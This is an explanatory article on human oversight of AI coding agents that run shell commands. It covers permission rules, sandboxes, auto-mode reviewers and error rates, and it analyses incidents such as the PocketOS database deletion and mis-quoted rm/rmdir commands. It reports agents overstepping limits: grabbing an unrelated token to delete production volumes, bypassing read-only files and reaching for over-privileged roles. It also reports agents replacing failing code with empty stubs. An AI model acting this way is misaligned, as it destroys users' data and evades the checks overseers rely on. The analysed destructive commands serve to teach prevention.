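# Human oversight of AI agents that execute commands: small errors, environment mistakes and unreviewed actions

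## How an AI agent runs a command, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly calling tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely mainly on the command shell, the text interface through which programmers and administrators copy files, install software, query databases and restart servers. An agent with a shell can carry out a bad idea itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest it to a person, who decides whether to follow it. The agent may take dozens of actions before anyone reads the first.

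Human oversight of an AI agent includes every means a person has to limit what it does, see what it is doing, and stop it or undo its actions. Until recently, that mostly meant clicking "approve" before each command. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in "auto mode", where a second model reviews commands instead of the person, and OpenAI lets Codex run many commands without review if they stay within set limits. To see where a person can still step in, we need to know something about how an agent runs a command. Following a small request from start to finish shows most of the process.

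### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types "remove the old build files". A compiler generates build files from source code, so the developer can generate them again and the request carries little risk.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), consisting of the model, the harness, the environment in which actions have their effects, and the user or institution that assigns the task. The harness is the program around the model that receives the commands the model proposes, applies the permission rules, runs the commands and returns the output. Claude Code, for example, is a harness for the model Claude.

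In the setup described in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, the model only proposes commands. It returns a block of text that names a command, and the developer's application runs the command and sends back its output. To delete the build files, the model might first propose `ls`, which lists the contents of a folder. The list includes a folder called `build`, so the model next proposes `rm -r build/*`. `rm` deletes, `-r` extends the deletion to folders and everything inside them, and the asterisk stands for any name.

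Before either command runs, the harness compares it with its saved rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic explains that a broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule. `ls` needs no rule, because Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands that it runs without asking. `rm` is not on that list, and in Manual mode, where the person does the reviewing, the developer now gets a permission prompt to allow or refuse this one action. Some prompts also offer "Yes, and don't ask again", which for a shell command saves an allow rule that lets matching commands run unprompted in every later session in that project.

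The harness enforces these rules regardless of what the model has read. If the developer writes "never touch anything outside build" in the instructions, that affects what the model proposes but doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

Once the developer approves the command, the harness passes it to a shell, in this case Bash. GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the Bash manual, lists seven steps: the shell reads the text, breaks it into words and operators, parses those into commands, performs expansions, sets up any redirections (sending output to a file, for example), executes the command, and optionally waits for it to finish. Expansion matters most here. The shell replaces `build/*`, the pattern the developer approved, with the names of the actual files, and `rm` receives that list, which might contain three or four thousand names. The shell also fills in environment variables, which are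 stored named values such as `$HOME` for the user's home folder.

That list depends partly on the environment state, which is everything a command depends on that is not in its text. This includes the working directory, the variables, the files and links on disk, and the programs already running. For example, `build/*` is not a full path, so the shell looks for `build` inside the working directory, the folder it is currently using. Harnesses handle this state differently. The design in Anthropic's developer guide keeps one shell running, so a variable set in one command is still set in later ones. Claude Code starts a separate process for each command. According to Anthropic, variables set in one command are gone by the next, and in the main session a change of directory carries over only if the command succeeded and ended inside the project or another folder the user has added.

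A process is a running program. The `rm` process has the rights of the account that started it, which is normally the developer's own. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." To reach another machine or an online service, a process also needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves who is making the request. Credentials are often stored in files or environment variables that any process from the same account can read.

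Many teams run a production copy of a system, which real users depend on, and a staging copy for testing. Deleting the same files from a server can be routine on staging but cause an outage on production. The only difference may be an address or a credential that doesn't appear in the command.

When `rm` finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that is zero for success and usually nonzero for failure. The harness sends the model the output and reports any failure, and the model either proposes another command or reports that the job is done. The code is zero if `rm` deleted the files on its list, even if they were the wrong files. A nonzero code doesn't always mean that something went wrong. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing, so Claude Code treats 1 as a normal result for `grep` and a few similar programs, and as a failure for everything else.

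### Permission and sandbox

Permission determines whether a command runs. A sandbox limits what the command can read, write or connect to while it runs, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces that limit. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Sandbox* both make this distinction, and slides from UT Austin summarize it as two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" People easily confuse the two because both stop agents from doing things and both are configured in the same settings file.

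Approving a command does not limit what it can do. Suppose the model proposes `make clean`, a common command that runs whatever cleanup script the project defines. The developer sees two words that look harmless and approves them. The script then runs with all the permissions of the developer's account, so it could delete files outside the build folder.

On its own, a sandbox that allows writes only inside the project prevents a mistaken `rm` from emptying the home folder. The command can still delete the project, including its source code, and Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can do this. The sandbox does not distinguish the project files the developer wanted to keep from the rest.

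In Codex, approval is mostly permission to step outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard setting for a version-controlled folder lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the workspace, with the network off, and requires approval when a command needs to go further. Under that setting, the agent would delete the build files without a prompt. OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that can give approval instead of a person. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to this automated reviewer. It denied seven, and in three of those cases the agent stopped and asked the user.

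Neither safeguard covers everything. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while only the permission rules control the file-editing tools.

### Where a person can act

A person can first step in when writing the request. At this stage they can see only their own wording and what they already know about the project, but the wording affects what the agent does. For example, "old build files" could mean last month's or all of them. The person can also state limits, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and in auto mode Claude Code's reviewer will block matching actions until the person lifts the limit. The reviewer rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

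If the person asks for a plan, the agent writes one next. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a proposal, but it normally can't edit anything until the person accepts. The person sees the intended approach and can rewrite it in a text editor, but they don't see every command that will follow. One of the approval options also switches to auto mode, so accepting the plan can also determine who reviews the commands. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a person could approve a plan by accident.

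A permission prompt gives a person the closest view of a command before it runs. It shows a short description and the command text before the shell expands it. The person can attach a comment to their answer. The model receives a comment on "No" as the reason for refusal, but it receives a comment on "Yes" only after the command has run, so "Yes, but only last month's files" does not limit what the command does. Zhu and Cai add that prompts can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, so users may approve a fair number of them quickly.

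Auto mode removes most of these prompts. If Claude Code detects an `rm` or `rmdir` command that targets the root of the disk, the home folder or the working directory itself, no allow rule can approve it. In a terminal, the person gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and if nobody answers, Claude Code blocks the command. The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and it can miss some of those commands.

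A person can also watch the session, where commands and their output appear as the agent works. This helps them notice when the agent is drifting from the task, but it is much less useful for catching a single bad command, which is already running by the time they see it. They see even less when the agent gives part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation, because only the subagent's final result returns to the main conversation. Any permission prompts from a background subagent still appear in the main session, labelled with the subagent's name.

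Interrupting works better on slow actions than on fast ones. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the running call at once, while a typed correction waits until the current calls finish. Deleting a small folder takes a fraction of a second, so neither can stop it in time, but a long database job leaves time to react. This is one reason to heed Zhu and Cai's warning against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

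The last point at which a person can step in is when reviewing the result. For source code, this often gives the best view of what the agent did, because version control (software, usually git, that records every saved state of a project) can show each changed line. OpenAI advises Codex users to start from a clean state, commit often, and review the agent's changes as they would a colleague's. But developers usually set git to ignore build files, so it would probably show no changes after the deletion in our example. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the person can undo edits, but these snapshots don't cover changes to databases and other remote systems. A log may be the only record of those changes. Anthropic's developer guide recommends logging every command before it runs, so that even a command that hangs is recorded.

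### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might do something the person doesn't want. The agent may be overeager, understanding the goal but going beyond what the person would approve, perhaps by deleting a folder of test data because it looked old. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming the `build` folder is private when colleagues share it. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned, pursuing a goal of its own.

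In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in git). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Other agents in the log uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted to change the structure of a production database.

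Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness, but it also describes a misread instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake. The two are hard to separate, and the difference hardly matters to the person at the prompt, because the command text is the same either way and the remedy is still to block it. Deliberate attacks and misaligned models raise further problems, since an attacker or a determined agent may try to get around the block. The concern here is mostly with overeager help and honest mistakes, which happen on legitimate tasks when nobody is trying to cause harm.

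## Why execution amplifies good and bad plans alike

Someone who runs a chatbot's commands by hand may notice along the way that something is wrong. An agent runs the commands itself, which saves the person a lot of tedious work when the plan is sound. But it carries out a faulty plan just as competently, and the person loses several chances to notice the fault.

### What changes when advice becomes action

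An agent can try a dozen fixes for a failing test while the developer is at lunch, and it can do damage just as fast. A person following written advice might run five commands and then stop to think, whereas an agent may run hundreds, using the output of each to choose the next. This lets it trace bugs that nobody would have the patience to trace by hand, but it also means that a lot of later work can depend on an early mistake. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent passed the tests for one task but left a requirement unmet, then failed a later task because it was building on its own earlier code. The agent solved the same later task when it started from the human developers' code.

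Credentials widen what those steps can affect. An agent that can read a server's password can restart the server at three in the morning, but it can also restart the wrong one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice of simulated tools, each of which could finish the task alone, and found that many models chose a more powerful tool than they needed or switched to one after a temporary failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company, in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer blocked it.

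Agents are also persistent, which people generally want. If a library is missing, the agent should install it and carry on. But some obstacles are there on purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) put obstacles in the way of otherwise solvable repair tasks and concluded that agents treat an impasse as "a puzzle to crack rather than a signal to stop". Training may explain part of this, since developers often reward coding models for code that passes tests and not for stopping to ask. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, simulated sessions in which the file an agent had to edit was read-only. The three models they tested usually changed the file's permissions or found another way around the restriction. When the researchers added a written rule against this, two of the models stopped doing it completely and the third did it much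 less often, so the models may often have mistaken the read-only setting for an ordinary fault.

During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers that a computing cluster runs as a unit) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't explain what Claude was trying to achieve, but a person would have needed a good script and a fair amount of confidence to attempt the same thing.

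### How small error rates add up

Suppose every command has the same small chance p of causing a serious error, and that errors are independent, so an error in one command tells us nothing about the others. The chance that a single command goes well is 1 − p. The chance that n commands all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one serious error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

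If each command independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is about 4.9% over 50 commands, passes 50% at 693, and reaches about 63% at 1,000. A developer who watched such an agent for an afternoon would probably see no serious errors and might conclude that it was safe to leave alone.

Tests and self-correction lower the figure. If they catch nine in ten errors before those errors do harm, p falls to 0.0001 and the chance over 1,000 commands drops to about 9.5%. They work best on errors that produce a visible signal. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions. Where the logs showed how a problem ended, the agent had fixed it unprompted in only about 3% of cases. The share was about 20% for malformed commands and wrong paths, which usually produce an immediate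 error message. Both figures probably understate self-correction, because the study counted only problems that a developer complained about. Still, some errors produce no signal, such as an `rm` command that deletes the wrong files.

A wrong assumption raises the chance of a serious error, because it makes many commands risky at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is right about which server it is using in 99 sessions out of 100, with the same error rate of 0.001 per command. In the remaining session it has the wrong server, and each command has a 10% chance of doing serious harm. Over 50 commands, the overall chance of at least one serious error rises only slightly, from 4.9% to 5.8%, but the session on the wrong server will almost certainly contain a serious error, and on average it will contain five. Someone who knew only the average error rate, about 0.002 per command,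 would get 9.5% from the formula. They would expect too many bad sessions and underestimate how bad each one could be.

Real sessions show some of this clustering. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a problem, the next session in the same project also had a problem 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Malformed commands and wrong paths were especially likely to recur, at about four times the rate expected by chance. Some projects may be harder than others, but a wrong setting that nobody corrects would produce the same pattern.

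Out-of-date instructions can also lead a competent agent to carry out a bad plan thoroughly. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents projects in which the instruction file contradicted the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex followed the file and rewrote working code across several files to match it, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code didn't rewrite existing code in any run, and adding one sentence to the instructions stopped Codex from doing so as well.

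### A sound plan: the Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, how Claude did this in 11 days while he supervised. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he has an interest in telling a success story, but he is quite open about what went wrong.

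The original program had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning.

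Bun also had an unusually good way to check the result. Its tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions, and on some platforms they made more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which his team has since fixed. The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Willison (2026) later found signs in his own installed copy of Claude Code that it ran on the new version, as Sumner had said.

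About two minutes into the full run, one copy of Claude ran `git stash`, which sets unfinished changes aside. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back, and then came a `git reset`, which discards them. Each command might have been reasonable for an agent working alone, but these agents shared a folder. Later, Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. With dozens of agents at work, one misreading could quickly spread through a lot of code. Corrections also spread this way. Sumner changed the shared instructions instead of repairing files by hand, and within a few hours the stand-ins stopped appearing.

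None of these mistakes reached Bun's users, because the agents worked on a separate branch until the tests passed. This made it fairly low-risk to run 64 agents that could make mistakes quickly.

There is less evidence on how much ordinary teams gain. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). Anthropic is measuring its own product, the people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Google's 2025 DORA report, an annual survey-based study of how organizations build software, looked at AI assistance more broadly and described it as an amplifier of both the strengths of organizations that already work well and the dysfunctions of those that don't. That fits the Bun port, whose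 tests existed long before the agents.

### A faulty plan: the PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud provider. Most public information about the agent's actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

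According to the founder, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its credentials didn't match. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, including those in production.

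The agent then used a single call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the provider instructions, to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the call deleted those too. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

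The agent's speed, reach and persistence all contributed to the damage, but the same traits could have been useful. If the agent had found the correct staging credential and finished the job, the developer would have had little reason to complain that it kept trying. A single command was enough to cause the damage because the token gave access to production and the backups were not stored separately.

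The accounts from the people and companies involved differ mainly in what they emphasize:

- **The founder.** In the passages that 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes, Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" and that Railway asked for no confirmation. He put the loss at three months of reservation data, along with new customer signups. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he placed more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model: the unconfirmed deletion, the backups on the same volume and the tokens with broad permissions.
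- **The cloud provider.** Railway's first messages suggested that it couldn't recover the data. A few days later, it did. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and had said that this should never happen again. Railway also announced new guardrails and extended its existing policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.
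- **The tool maker.** Cursor does not appear to have published an account of its own. Crane shared a written response from the agent, which he called a confession, but a model's explanation after the fact isn't a reliable record of why it acted.

An earlier deletion, in July 2025, involved an agent from the coding company Replit. The investor Jason Lemkin had clearly told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction, and the agent deleted data from a production database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

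### How often agents exceed or guess at a request

Tang and colleagues studied real sessions, which give a better idea of how common this is than two famous deletions can. They used logs that developers had chosen to publish from 1,639 projects, and had a language model pick out episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such episodes. Human reviewers checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

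In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken a limit that the developer had stated explicitly. But in 90.5% of all episodes the only harm was lost effort or trust, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 did damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's git history and deleted uncommitted work. This is fairly reassuring, but developers were around to object. Of the episodes with a resolution in the logs, 91% were resolved only after the developer explicitly pushed back. The logs also leave out damage that nobody noticed or mentioned. Command-line sessions had a higher share of broken limits than code editor sessions (49% against 32%), and when they did damage, it more often reached systems outside the project.

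Qu and colleagues measured a narrower problem, agents that complete a harmless request but also do something the user never authorized. They built 500 scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times across four agent products, with permission prompts turned off. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious junk and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder. The researchers scored each run by applying fixed rules to logs of the agent's actions and snapshots of the files, so no model had to judge whether the agent had exceeded what the user authorized.

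The harness made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask more often. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, although the researchers excluded runs that timed out, which may have inflated its result. The scoring rules also flagged some acceptable runs. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones were fine, all of them in one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, using scenarios designed to provoke it. Lim and Neo found low average overeagerness in newer models, though the models still sometimes treated a question about the code as a request to change it.

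Stating what an agent may touch seems to help, but it's hard to say how much. On 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, removing the paragraph that set these limits raised the rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the full set, where many other scenario details also varied, the gap for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. The larger gap probably reflects requests that are unusually easy to misread.

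Sometimes the right action is to do nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The agents changed the working code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Telling them to reproduce the bug first made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Telling them that they could reproduce the bug and then leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix did help. With that instruction, Sonnet 4.6 correctly made no change in 80.5% of cases, up from 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. But both models also became more likely to leave the code alone when the bug was only partly fixed, so the instruction made them more passive without making them much better at telling working code from broken code.

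In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vague requests in the kind of work that went wrong at PocketOS, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. They wrote each of 69 tasks in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it pointed to a contained system or a shared production one. The correct action was the same in every version of a task. They ran all 2,208 versions on five combinations of model and harness, with confirmation turned off.

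When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Across all runs, including those in which they asked a question or did nothing, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%. Many requests were deliberately vague and some models were small, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The comparisons between versions are more informative. The agents acted in 64.0% of runs involving a shared production system and 65.5% of low-risk runs, whereas a careful engineer would hesitate longer before touching the production system.

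How precisely the request identified its target mattered far more. When the request named one exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were entirely correct. When it used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of runs the agent changed something the user hadn't meant.

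## How small errors send a command to the wrong target

An agent's command can affect the wrong target even when the request names exactly one object. Sometimes a quotation mark, tilde or backslash makes the shell interpret the command differently from how the agent intended. In other cases the command is written correctly but the environment is in the wrong state, so the command reaches the wrong folder or database.

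Most public accounts of these accidents are forum or issue tracker posts by people who lost data. The posts are good evidence of how such accidents happen, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how often. In several cases, the only analysis of the cause comes from the person affected.

### An empty variable: the Mythic Society deletion

The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, keeps photographs and records of ancient stone inscriptions, temples and coins. On 19 July 2026, Udaya Kumar P L, who directs its inscriptions project, was using Claude Code to clear an application's cache, a store of temporary files that the application can rebuild. The application ran in WSL2, which is a Linux virtual machine inside Windows. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a secondhand account of the report that Udaya filed on GitHub, gives the command the agent wrote. It starts by finding the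 cache folders:

```
find /var/www/pawtucket/app/tmp -maxdepth 1 -type d -name "*ache*"
```

`find` searches a folder. Here `-maxdepth 1` stops it from going more than one level down, `-type d` limits the results to folders, and `-name "*ache*"` keeps only names that contain "ache", so that both "cache" and "Cache" match. So far the command is correct. The same line then continues with the deletion:

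```
-exec sudo -u www-data sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {} \;
```

`-exec` runs a command for each folder that `find` finds, replacing `{}` with the folder's path. `sudo -u www-data` runs that command under the web server's account. `sh -c` starts a second shell to run a piece of text as a script. The arguments after that text are numbered from zero, so `_` becomes `$0` and the cache folder's path becomes `$1`. The agent evidently wanted the second shell to delete everything inside the folder at `$1`.

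But the outer shell processes the whole line before the second shell exists, and it has a `$1` of its own. It works through the quoted text from left to right:

| Characters | What the outer shell does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| `"` | Starts a double-quoted string | nothing |
| `rm -rf` | Copies the text | `rm -rf` |
| `\"` | Treats the quotation mark as an ordinary character, because of the backslash | `"` |
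| `$1` | Substitutes its own first argument, which is empty | nothing |
| `\"` | Treats the quotation mark as an ordinary character | `"` |
| `/*` | Copies the text, because an asterisk has no special meaning inside double quotes | `/*` |
| `2>/dev/null` | Copies the text | `2>/dev/null` |
| `"` | Ends the string | nothing |

The second shell therefore received `rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null`. The quotation marks contain an empty string, so `""/*` is the same as `/*`, which means everything at the top level of the disk. The second shell had the right path in its own `$1`, but the command no longer referred to that variable.

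Single quotes would have prevented this, because a shell doesn't expand anything inside them. The correct version is `sh -c 'rm -rf "$1"/*' _ {}`. Better still, `find` can delete files itself, without a second shell or nested quotes.

Some ordinary protections did not help here. The standard Linux `rm` refuses to delete `/`, but the second shell had already turned `/*` into a list of top-level folders, so `rm` never received `/` as a target. A permission rule that searches the command text for `rm -rf /` would also have missed it, because the text the agent proposed had `$1` where the path should be. The web server's account normally can't delete most system files, so the command probably produced many "permission denied" messages, but its ending, `2>/dev/null`, discarded them.

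The deletion spread to the Windows C: and D: drives, which WSL2 makes available to Linux programs under `/mnt`. The CyberSec Guru says this happened partly because the process gained root (full administrator) rights, but nothing in the command would have given it those. A likelier explanation is that WSL2 by default lets any Linux account write to the Windows drives with the Windows user's rights.

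The deletion ran for about four minutes. The agent noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process, but an automated reviewer reportedly blocked it twice. Udaya eventually shut down WSL2 by hand. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

Putting `echo` in front of `rm` would have exposed the mistake at no risk. The second shell would have printed the command instead of running it, and the output would have begun with something like `rm -rf /bin /boot /dev`.

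### A tilde and a backslash

In a shell, an unquoted `~` at the start of a word stands for the user's home folder. Many other programs treat it as an ordinary character, so a program that receives the path `~/output` may create a folder named `~`. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code tried to remove a folder with that name by running `rm -rf ~`. The agent had the right name, but the shell expanded it to the home folder. `rm -rf ./~` would have targeted the right folder, because the tilde isn't at the start of the word.

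A month later another Claude Code user lost most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation after it read the log, which contained the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets are project folders, but the fourth, `~/`, is the home folder. Claude called the fourth an accident, which doesn't tell us much about why it was there. Anyone who read the whole command could have caught the error.

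On Windows, this problem involves the backslash, which is used in paths and on its own (`\`) means the root of the current drive. Bash uses a backslash to make a quotation mark an ordinary character, as in the `\"` of the Mythic Society command. PowerShell, the usual shell on Windows, uses a backtick for that and treats a backslash as plain text. An agent that writes Bash-style quotes in PowerShell can therefore produce a very different command.

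In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a report on Cursor's user forum, the agent wanted to delete one temporary folder after converting a spreadsheet. With the path shortened, it ran:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\...\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

`cmd` is an older Windows shell, and `rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. If PowerShell parses this line, it ends the quoted string at the second quotation mark, right after the backslash. That leaves `rmdir /s /q \`, which empties the current drive, and the rest of the path becomes a separate argument.

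The person who posted the report explains the parsing somewhat differently and also blames the shell's working directory, which was inside the folder. But the error messages listed paths that begin with a single backslash, such as `\Program Files\cursor`, which is what `rmdir` would print if its target had been `\`.

Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions on the D: drive in roughly 40 seconds. The temporary folder survived because the shell was still using it, so the agent concluded that the cleanup had failed. An agent that concludes this may well try again.

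Other users have reported similar errors. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the command was meant to delete an empty folder, and the user had to reinstall Windows. Cursor's separate file-deletion tool had asked for confirmation, but the shell command ran without asking. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the agent had administrator rights and was responding to the one-word request "sync". Blockchain News' *Claude Code mishap wipes 717GB in 90 seconds* is weaker evidence because it repeats a social media post, which described a Claude Code agent that sent `rd /S /Q \` to `cmd`.

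These are mostly users' own diagnoses, but Cursor replied in the forum thread *Critical incident* that it knows about this class of error. It added that the two Windows shells are also inconsistent in how they handle brackets and parentheses, which many web projects have in their folder names. Anyone with a Windows computer can check the quoting problem safely by replacing `rmdir /s /q` with `echo` and reading the output. PowerShell can delete a folder directly with `Remove-Item -LiteralPath`, so the agent didn't need a second shell.

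### Links that lead out of a folder

A correctly written command can still delete the wrong files if the folder it targets contains a link, which is an entry that leads to another place on the disk. Linux and macOS mainly use symbolic links, and Windows also has junctions, which connect one folder to another. Links let two copies of a project share one large dataset, for example. Deleting a link leaves the original files alone, but a program that follows the link and deletes what it finds will delete them.

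On Linux, `rm -r` removes links inside a folder without following them, but it can still delete files through a link in the path it is given. If `build` in the earlier example `rm -r build/*` is a link to a folder that colleagues share, the shell follows the link when it expands the asterisk, and `rm` then deletes the colleagues' files. Running `ls -ld build` first would show that `build` is a link and where it leads.

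In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The developer has since removed the original post. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged, and nobody seems to have independently confirmed its scale.

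The fullest account, in Russian, is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (the quotation means "I broke something"). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to other folders. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files in those folders instead of deleting the junctions themselves.

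The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the mirror, and the developer attributes the rest to the live project. Those deletions included parts of the `.git` folder, which holds the project's saved history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

If this analysis is right, the mistake was believing that everything under the mirror folder belonged to the mirror. A printed list of the files to delete might not have exposed it, because the path of a file reached through a junction starts with the mirror's name. The Windows command `dir /AL /S`, which lists the links in a folder and everything below it, would have found all 614. Counting the files would also have exposed the mistake, since the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the mirror held.

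Even a script that checks for links can miss junctions. Python has separate tests for symbolic links and junctions, and it had no junction test until version 3.12. Relying on `rm` on Windows isn't safe either. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists Claude Code accidents, including an earlier case in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and deleted a user's whole profile folder.

People also forget how they arranged their own disks. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who lost about 240 GB had moved the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders from C: to D:, which had more space. The user later asked Codex to move its work to D: for the same reason. It is less clear why the agent deleted the files, but it would have been wrong to assume that D: was a spare disk.

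### A missing state file

Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Its state file records the real servers, networks and databases it manages. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match the description, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded in the state file. Because `terraform destroy` is run without naming any server or database, what it deletes depends almost entirely on which state file is in use.

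In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the entire production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, his site offering data engineering courses. He describes how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one.

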